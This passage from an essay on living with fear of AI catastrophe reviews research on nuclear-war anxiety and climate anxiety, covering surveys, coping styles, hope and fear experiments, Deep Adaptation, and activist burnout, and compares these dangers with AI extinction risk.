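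Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying. The friend understands the diagnosis, doesn't believe she can change the odds, and goes on with her normal life. Some call her brave, and others say she is in denial. Fiske argues that if people are right that their own efforts would make no difference, it isn't irrational for them to stay fairly calm and do nothing. In a later article, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), she warns psychologists active on the issue against assuming that everyone shares their concern.

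The surveys partly support Anders. When people described a nuclear war, they used about twice as many abstract images as concrete ones and talked more about ruined buildings than injured people, but survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human misery. Most Americans knew that a nuclear war would be terrible without picturing it in much detail.

In November 1983, researchers got a chance to study how people react when they picture nuclear war. The television film *The Day After* showed the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States, and scores of studies measured its effects. Fiske reports that viewers thought about nuclear war more, became more pessimistic about food, shelter and medical care after an attack, and in some studies worried more. People who hadn't watched also thought about nuclear war more, apparently because of the publicity. These thoughts faded within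 weeks. The film had no measurable effect on opinions about arms control or on whether people believed they could influence events. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information.

A film can help people imagine a catastrophe, at least for a while, but this evidence suggests that fear alone doesn't lead many of them to protest. Fiske concludes that campaigners should pair frightening messages with actions that people think would work and feel able to take. MIRI's film about superintelligence faces the same problem. It may have more room to change opinions, though, because views on AI are newer and less settled, while most Americans already favored a nuclear freeze in 1983.

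### What set activists apart

Antinuclear activists were only somewhat more worried than other people. According to Fiske, the main differences were that they thought about nuclear war more often, typically for several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought war was likely but had nearly opposite beliefs about what could be done.

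| | Could citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | yes | no | more worry, political action |
| Survivalists | no | yes | little worry, private preparations |
| Most adults | probably not | no | occasional worry, no action |

Activists also tended to believe that they controlled their lives in general, and to have friends and family who approved of their activism. These studies mostly compared people at a single point in time, so campaigning may have produced some of the activists' confidence. For example, helping to organize a large march gives people a reason to think that marches matter.

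In several studies, antinuclear activists reported more anxiety and anger than other people but less hopelessness. Among young people in Finland and Toronto, those who thought they could help prevent a nuclear war were also more frightened of one. Someone who believes the outcome is still open has a reason to keep thinking about it. If people respond to AI the same way, joining a campaign may relieve despair without bringing calm, and a campaigner who still sleeps badly hasn't necessarily failed to cope.

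Findings conflict on whether worried people were otherwise doing well. In California, the most worried students had higher self-esteem, talked more with their parents and were more hopeful about preventing a war. But *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987) found that among 270 Midwestern adolescents, those who felt most threatened were more pessimistic about their own futures as well as the world's. Other research that Fiske cites links nuclear anxiety to low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of support. Some of these differences may arise because "worry" probably covers both an interest in world affairs and a general tendency to be anxious.

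One preliminary survey identified a smaller group, "altruistic fatalists", who thought a nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent, and believed they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety and resemble the people who describe themselves as calm about AI. Activism may require believing that action can work, but some people evidently found a purpose without that belief.

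### Whether early fear predicted later distress

Nearly all these surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show what became of the frightened children. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) followed a group of Finnish students for about five years. In the weeks before the Persian Gulf War of January 1991, when the students were around 17, they reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month. In 1995 they completed a standard questionnaire about symptoms such as anxiety, depression and sleeplessness.

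| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | Students | Share with a probable mental disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 262 | 24% |
| less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of a disorder were about twice as high in the most fearful group as among those who had never been afraid, which means the risk was less than double. A general tendency to be anxious predicted later trouble much better, with odds about 4.5 times as high for the most anxious students as for the least.

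The study is useful because it measured fear before symptoms and excluded anyone who had already used mental health services by 1991. But fewer than half of the original students agreed to the follow-up. The researchers also don't appear to have given the symptom questionnaire at the start, so some students may already have been unwell. The Cold War was over by 1995, so it is unlikely that many were distressed because they still expected a nuclear war. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear may have been a sign of an existing vulnerability rather than a cause of the later disorder. Either way, a parent whose teenager is afraid of AI every week has a reason to ask how they are doing in general.

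Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived research on the fear of nuclear war. For *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (2022), Hajek, Kretzler and König surveyed 3,091 adults that March and found that those with more fear of nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports a similar link among Czech university students. Nearly a quarter of the students had begun preparing for a nuclear accident, for instance by looking for a shelter or stockpiling food. Both studies measured people only once, so depression could have caused the fear.

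### How far the comparison goes

Somebody has to order a nuclear attack, and for most of the Cold War any leader who did so could expect to lose his own cities. Frightened people could take some comfort in the thought that the other side wanted to live too. The kind of AI catastrophe Yudkowsky expects doesn't require such an order. A company could cause one while trying to build a profitable product, and deterrence does little to stop people who don't believe they are doing anything dangerous. The contrast isn't complete, because a false alarm could have started a nuclear war by mistake.

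The danger from the bomb was also public knowledge. The bomb had destroyed two cities, and schools held air-raid drills. According to *From Activism to Apathy*, the Kennedy administration answered a flood of panicky requests during the 1961 confrontation over Berlin by distributing 35 million copies of a civil defense booklet. No one who feared nuclear war had to persuade a therapist that the weapons existed, whereas Bella's therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational. But people could still be alone with their fear. In Goldenring and Doctor's survey, 51% of students had never talked to their parents about nuclear war.

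The nuclear war that people feared has not happened. How much this discredits their fear depends on how high a risk they had forecast, though people sometimes take it as proof that the fear was foolish and that fear of AI will look foolish too. If the risk had been 10% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.9⁷⁷, or about 0.03%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, so a war would still have been more likely than not. At 0.1% a year it would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it favors 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one.

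Evidence from inside the crises suggests that the risk of nuclear war was not always small. Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* quotes Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, who thought during the crisis that he "might never see another Saturday night". The people who worried may also have helped prevent a nuclear war, if their pressure contributed to treaties and more cautious leaders, though this can't be tested. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) suggests that nuclear threats may have returned to levels not seen since the worst periods of the Cold War.

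If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the peaceful years, and philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence that the risk was low. The problem is smaller for nuclear war than for an AI that kills everybody, because many people would probably have survived a nuclear war.

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on how AI systems work and what people do with them, so the nuclear record is little help in estimating it. But the record does show that a frightening forecast can be reasonable and still not come true, and that people who planned only for the war would have been badly prepared for the decades that followed. Likewise, if humanity is still here in 2036, that will be strong evidence against a forecast that gave a 95% chance of catastrophe by then, but very weak evidence against one that gave 10%.

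## What research on climate anxiety has found

Climate change, like nuclear weapons before it, has let psychologists study people who fear for humanity's future. Climate anxiety is persistent worry or distress about climate change, whether or not it impairs daily life. Psychologists have surveyed people about it in dozens of countries. Unlike most of those who studied fear of nuclear weapons, they have also run experiments on whether hope or fear makes people act.

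### Surveys of young people

For *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil, Finland and the United States. The polling company Kantar recruited them through online panels, whose members collect points for answering surveys, and set quotas for age, gender and region. Kantar told people how long the survey would take but not what it was about, so anxious people had no special reason to start it. Greenberg's survey and the early nuclear ones lacked this protection. Still, 15,543 people began the survey, and some who dropped out may have done so because the subject didn't interest them.

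Two years later, Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues asked 15,793 Americans in the same age group many of the same questions for *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (2024).

| What respondents reported | Ten countries, 2021 | United States, 2021 | United States, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least moderately worried about climate change | 84% | 75% | 85% |
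| afraid | 67% | 54% | 65% |
| think the future is frightening | 75% | 68% | 76% |
| think humanity is doomed | 56% | 46% | 63% |
| hesitant to have children | 39% | 36% | 52% |
| feelings about climate change harm daily life | 45% | 26% | 38% |

Most of the apparent rise in young Americans' gloom between 2021 and 2023 could come from a change in the answer options. In 2021 people could answer only yes or no to every question in the table except the one about worry. In 2023 respondents chose from a scale, and Lewandowski and colleagues counted "moderately" or higher as a yes. Someone who would have said no to "humanity is doomed" might well have picked "moderately". The question about worry used a scale in both years, so the rise from 75% to 85% is better evidence of a real change.

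Hickman and colleagues asked whether climate change made people think that humanity was doomed. They did not ask how likely people considered extinction or when they expected it, so answering yes indicates a much less definite belief than giving a P(doom). The share who said yes ranged from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India. About 31% of the whole sample said that climate change made them feel optimistic.

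The campaign group Avaaz paid for both surveys but had no part in analyzing the results. A bigger problem is Hickman and colleagues' conclusion that government inaction contributes to young people's distress. Among equally worried people, those who felt more betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about the future (a correlation of 0.32). Inaction may contribute to this distress, but people who are gloomy for other reasons could also judge their governments more harshly.

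The American survey comes close to Scheffler's question about which activities would lose their point. About 58% of respondents said that climate change made them question whether the work they put into a career would matter, and 60% said the same of their education. This supports his prediction that a threatened future makes present effort feel less worthwhile. But the respondents did not necessarily expect humanity to end, and nobody checked whether those who questioned their education had stopped studying.

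Research on having children has a similar gap between intentions and behavior. *From conception to care*, a systematic review, reports that people who are more concerned about climate change tend to want fewer children, especially in Europe. Many people who hesitate at twenty become parents at thirty-five, so researchers would need to follow them for years to learn how many stayed childless because of the worry.

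Figures from other surveys vary widely with the wording. In a study of 32 countries, 46% of participants were very or extremely worried about climate change, but 28% were very or extremely anxious, according to the review *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*. In Canada, 36% of adolescents in one survey said climate change affected their mental health. *Canadian adolescents’ perceptions of how climate change is impacting their mental health* contrasts this with an earlier survey of people aged 16 to 25, where the figure was almost 78%.

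### Worry and impairment

The psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published the most widely used scale of climate anxiety in 2020. It has 13 items, which *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* divides into two groups. Eight concern thoughts and feelings, such as nightmares, crying or trouble concentrating because of climate change, and five concern daily functioning, such as trouble finishing schoolwork or getting along with friends. Researchers disagree about whether the two groups measure separate things, as Mouguiama-Daouda, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Measurement of Climate Change Anxiety*. The scale measures how much worry about climate change disrupts a person's life, so someone who is very worried but sleeps and works normally will get a low score.

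People answer each item from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"), so totals run from 13 to 65. *Mental health after compounding natural hazard exposure in New South Wales* treats a total of 21 or more as a sign of mild to moderate distress. Somebody who answered "rarely" to eight items and "never" to the rest would score exactly 21. The number of people a study reports as reaching this threshold may therefore include many who are coping fairly well.

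Kühner and Zacher (2026), in *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, surveyed 1,152 German adults up to four times over nine months and measured worry and impairment separately. Average worry was moderate, at 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Average impairment was only 1.7 on Clayton and Karazsia's scale, which ran from 1 to 7 in this study. People who worried more also tended to report more impairment, but the correlation was 0.44, so many could have had one without the other. In Hickman and colleagues' survey, the correlation between worry and harm to daily life was only 0.22.

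Kühner and Zacher also gave participants two tests of their knowledge about climate change. People who knew more were more worried but slightly less impaired, whereas the researchers had expected them to be more worried and more impaired. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that learning about a danger will make it impossible to live with. It doesn't show that studying the subject protects people, because those who are coping well may find it easier to study. When a person's own score rose or fell between surveys, their impairment did not change with it.

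The largest summary of the research, a 2025 meta-analysis led by Kühner, combined 94 studies of about 170,000 adults. Dunne (2025), in *What is 'climate anxiety'?*, reports that people with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing but did more about climate change. Kühner told her that climate anxiety is a normal reaction to a real threat, not a disease, but that people need support if it affects their sleep or daily functioning. The meta-analysis counted both worry and anxiety as climate anxiety, so its main result can't show whether the people who acted more were also the ones with lower wellbeing.

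*Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?* suggests that people who act on climate change may be worried rather than anxious. In a representative Spanish sample, worry helped explain why people who took climate change seriously were willing to act on it, while anxiety did not. Environmental activists didn't score high on anxiety either, though they were more aware of the danger than other people. These findings are a reason to doubt that people have to suffer to take a threat seriously.

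*Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change* reports on a nationally representative sample of 1,006 young adults in the Netherlands. Their median score was 11 for climate anxiety and 25 for general anxiety, and people with more of one tended to have more of the other. A therapist who treated only their climate anxiety would miss most of what was troubling them.

### Three ways of coping

For *How do children cope with global climate change?* (2012), the Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala surveyed 293 twelve-year-olds in their classrooms in late 2009. She gave them a list of things people do or think when reminded of climate change, and their answers fell into three groups.

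- **Problem-focused coping** means looking for ways to solve the problem. These children thought about what they could do, searched for information and talked about it with family and friends.
- **Playing down the threat** is a form of avoidance. These children agreed that the problem was exaggerated, or that they couldn't be bothered to care.
- **Meaning-focused coping** draws on values, trust and purpose while admitting that the threat is real. These children had faith in humanity, trusted scientists to find a solution, or thought that people have to have hope even when a problem is big.

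Many children used more than one kind of coping. The table shows how strongly each kind correlated with other things Ojala measured, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

| | Problem-focused | Playing down the threat | Meaning-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| environmentally friendly behavior | 0.70 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| belief that people can help solve the problem | 0.51 | −0.39 | 0.43 |
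| anxious or depressed feelings in the past week | 0.19 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| satisfaction with life | no clear link | no clear link | 0.22 |
| optimism about climate change | 0.18 | no clear link | 0.61 |

In Ojala's study, children who focused on the problem took the most action but felt somewhat worse. Those who played down the problem felt a little better but did less. Only meaning-focused coping was associated with both more action and better mood. The figure of 0.70 is probably inflated, because Ojala counted talking to other people about the environment as both coping and behavior.

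Ojala also found that meaning-focused coping seemed to protect children who did a lot of problem-focused coping. Problem-focused coping was clearly linked to more anxious and depressed feelings among children who used little meaning-focused coping, but among those who used a lot, the link was weak enough to be due to chance. A sense of purpose in life had a similar effect. But among children who did little problem-focused coping, those with a strong sense of purpose felt worse than those without one, a result Ojala suspected might be a fluke.

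The link between problem-focused coping and low mood disappeared once Ojala took worry about climate change into account. Looking for solutions may have made children more worried. She also suggests the reverse, that children who already felt anxious worried more about the climate and looked harder for something to do. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

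*Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013) found the same three kinds of coping among 321 older students. *Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change* reports on another Ojala study, of 348 people from late childhood to early adulthood. Meaning-focused coping was their main source of hope, while they mostly managed worry by distancing themselves from the problem or trying to solve it. *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change* criticizes the second Ojala study for describing its sampling poorly. The pattern may also depend on the country. *Psychometric properties of an Adapted Climate Change Coping Scale* (2025) reports that every kind of coping on a scale adapted for Canadian adolescents was associated with better wellbeing.

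Ojala's version of meaning-focused coping depends heavily on trusting that somebody will solve the problem. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 95% can't agree that scientists will find a solution, and Yudkowsky would call that belief a comforting falsehood. The broader idea, which the psychologist Susan Folkman developed partly through research on people caring for dying partners, also includes revising one's goals and finding benefits in a bad situation. Sabien revises his goals when he judges himself by his effort. Goal revision fits his situation better, but Ojala's scale didn't measure it, so her results are not evidence that his method works.

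### Whether hope makes people act

Some campaigners think people need hope before they will act. Others suspect that hope, like a drug, makes people complacent. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 studies that measured how hope relates to climate action, support for climate policies or wanting to learn more.

More hopeful people did slightly more about climate change, with an average correlation of 0.18, but the link depended strongly on what they were hopeful about. People who felt hopeful about actions they could take themselves were considerably more engaged (0.40), while those who were hopeful because they thought climate change wasn't a serious problem were considerably less engaged (−0.40). Hope about climate change in general was only weakly linked to action (0.13).

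These correlations don't show that hope causes action, since taking part in a campaign can also make people hopeful. Experiments, which are better evidence, found that messages and exercises meant to raise hope increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations on average. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Messages about how society could solve the problem had no clear effect, even though they were the most common kind.

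Two longer interventions, including a training program, had a much larger average effect of 0.49. But both studies compared people before and after without a control group, so the improvement may have come from something else, such as a wish to please the researchers. *Hope for helping the earth* (Swim, 2023), a training study of people who teach visitors at science centers, reports that participants talked about climate change more often six months later. The increase was largest among those who had come to see more ways of discussing it, while gaining willpower made no clear difference. This fits the meta-analysis and suggests that a person who feels stuck should look for a specific task before trying to feel more hopeful.

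Only three of the 24 experiments in the meta-analysis checked whether the effects lasted, and only one of the 46 studies focused on climate activists. The research is therefore little help in understanding what sustains someone who has already worked on a problem for ten years. It also provides little evidence that hope makes people lazy, unless the hope comes from denying the danger.

### Whether fear or despair makes people act

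*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies with 34,206 participants. People with more eco-anxiety tended to do more for the environment, with an average correlation of 0.24. The link was stronger for public actions such as activism (0.36) than for private ones such as saving energy (0.22). But results varied widely, and a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, which means that anxiety may go with doing less in some groups.

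This again doesn't show whether anxiety leads to activism or the reverse, because the time activists spend reading about the danger could make them anxious. A better test is to frighten people chosen at random. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) describes an experiment that tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach, which used "doom and gloom" messages to provoke negative emotions, raised people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1%. This was far more than any approach raised belief in climate change or support for policies.

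Sharing a post takes a few seconds, but the researchers also gave people a tedious task that would get real trees planted. No approach made people do more of the task, and the doom messages made them do less. Those messages also reduced support for climate policies among skeptics. Coxon's resignation post shows how far an alarming message about AI can spread, but this evidence suggests that its audience may not have become more willing to do something difficult.

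None of these experiments tested despair in the sense of believing that nothing can help. The doom messages described frightening consequences but didn't tell people that effort was useless. There may never be a good experiment on this kind of despair, because researchers would have ethical reasons not to induce it in thousands of strangers.

The American survey offers indirect evidence that people can report despair and still intend to act. About 51% of respondents said that climate change made them feel at least moderate despair, and 73% said they were likely to vote for candidates with aggressive climate policies, so at least 24% or so must have said both. But the survey didn't define despair, and many of these people may have meant sadness. Voting is also easier than years of campaigning.

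### Starting from accepted collapse

Some writers on climate change think people should prepare to live through a catastrophe instead of hoping to prevent it. In 2018 Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, argued in a paper called *Deep Adaptation* that climate change would soon cause societies to collapse and that this was now inevitable. Reviewers for an academic journal had asked for major changes, so he released the paper through his university instead. Hundreds of thousands of people downloaded it.

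Bendell organized his advice around four questions, which are roughly:

1. What do we most want to keep, and how can we keep it?
2. What do we need to give up so that we don't make matters worse?
3. What older skills or customs could we bring back to help us?
4. With whom, and with what, should we make peace?

A family could answer Bendell's questions by learning to grow food, moving away from a coast that is likely to flood, and ending a long quarrel with a relative. Most of these steps are robust because they would be worthwhile even if Bendell turned out to be wrong.

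Michael Dowd, an American former pastor who died in 2023, went further toward acceptance. He thought nothing could save industrial civilization, and used "post-doom" to mean the calm and gratitude he believed people could reach after grieving for it. He recorded long conversations with others who felt they had reached that state. He still wanted people to do what would help life after the collapse, and his wife, the science writer Connie Barlow, worked on moving an endangered tree to cooler places. Dowd's path from grief to calm resembles Duleba's, and his conversations gave people the kind of company that Macy offered in her workshops.

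Climate scientists have severely criticized Bendell's forecast. In 2020 the researchers Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt published a detailed rebuttal. They accused him of misusing the science on tipping points and of writing as though climate models predicted the collapse of societies. Bendell had relied partly on the idea that warming could release huge amounts of methane from the Arctic seabed. The United Nations' climate panel concluded in 2021 that this source was very unlikely to add noticeably to emissions this century. Bendell revised his paper but still expected collapse.

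Bendell's critics argue persuasively against his claim that collapse is inevitable. Climate models project temperatures and rainfall, but whether a society collapses also depends on its politics, wealth and luck. Nobody has a tested method for predicting that. For the same reason, nobody can rule collapse out, so Bendell could reasonably have called it a serious risk.

The climate scientist Michael Mann objects instead that doom talk discourages action as effectively as denial does, because people who think the worst is certain have no reason to cut emissions. The results of the tree-planting task give him some support. But Bendell influenced members of Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018, and wrote a chapter for its handbook. At least some people accepted his forecast and then blocked roads to demand lower emissions. They may have hoped to make the collapse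 less severe, or simply thought that protesting was right. Doom talk probably discourages only some readers, and no study appears to have counted them.

### Burnout among climate activists

No reliable figure seems to exist for how many climate activists burn out. As with AI safety, those who burned out worst may have left before anyone could survey them. Most of the available evidence is about what eases or worsens the strain.

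People who feel personally responsible for a global problem seem to be at particular risk. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* warns that problem-focused coping can lead to guilt or burnout, because no individual can solve climate change. In an account of her research published by Tufts University, Ojala suggests that because her early studies predated the large youth protests, participants may have thought only about small everyday actions and felt that everything depended on them.

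Later research in Finland supports this explanation. Its studies each included between 650 and 3,000 adolescents, some for as long as three years. The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* reports that environmentally friendly behavior alone can increase distress, and recommends strengthening young people's trust in what communities can do together. *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, a study of people in Poland, similarly draws on earlier work to argue that acting alone can add to distress, while acting with others can reduce it and give people a sense of purpose.

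In 2022 the psychologist Sarah Schwartz and her colleagues found that, among 284 American students, climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression mainly in those who took little part in collective action. Individual action made no such difference. But depression makes it harder to go to meetings, so the students who joined groups may already have been doing better.

Groups can also cause burnout. Many of the burned-out human rights activists interviewed by Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski described a culture of selflessness in which looking after themselves seemed like a betrayal of the cause. Greenberg also worried about this in communities whose members compete to work the hardest. A climate activist or AI safety researcher who joins a group for support could check whether its members take holidays.

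### Where AI differs

Climate harm increases with each fraction of a degree of warming. Even if governments miss their target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, holding it to 2.4°C instead of 2.5°C is still worthwhile, because fewer people will die in heatwaves and fewer homes will flood. A campaigner who loses one fight can move on to another that matters nearly as much. A student quoted in Ojala (2025), *Psychology and Climate*, says "Everyone can do a little", which is a sensible way to think about emissions because each small reduction helps by itself.

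Unlike climate damage, extinction can't be partly prevented. If an alignment method works on nine AI systems and the tenth kills everyone, the nine successes have saved nobody. Lowering the probability of extinction from 50% to 45% is still a great achievement, but nobody would see the improvement, whereas a climate campaigner can watch a coal plant close. People who work on AI risk therefore have to find encouragement in things they can observe, such as a law that passes or an experiment that works, without being sure that these have made anyone safer.

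Delaying a catastrophe would also be a partial success. If a treaty delayed one by five years and then failed, eight billion people would each have had up to five more years of life. Someone who considers anything short of permanent safety a complete failure overlooks this. Outcomes could also be better or worse if humans lost control, since people might live well or badly under AI systems they couldn't remove.

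Experts are also much more divided about AI. The researchers who ran the 63-country experiment wrote in Scientific American that 99% of expert climate scientists agree on the facts of climate change. AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction, and Field found that they split into two camps. A therapist can look up whether a client's fear of rising seas is realistic, but if the client fears superintelligence, she can learn only that some experts share the fear and others dismiss it. Kühner and Zacher could test people's knowledge because their questions had right answers, but nobody can yet write a similar test about what a superintelligence would do.

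Scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but not that civilization is about to collapse. Bendell went well beyond the consensus, and someone who is nearly certain of an AI catastrophe has more in common with him than with a typical climate scientist. Bendell's critics could compare his claims with a large body of measurements, while Yudkowsky's critics have much less data to check his forecast against. This makes the forecast harder to refute, but it also gives other people less reason to be certain of it.

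People can also do different things about the two dangers. Someone worried about the climate can cycle to work, although the Finnish research suggests this may not make her feel better. A nurse who fears superintelligence can do almost nothing comparable on her own, since no AI company will slow down because she stops using a chatbot. Her realistic options are mostly collective, such as joining a campaign or writing to a politician with other people. The climate studies link collective action to less distress, but they can't show how she would feel if she thought the campaign had a 2% chance of success.
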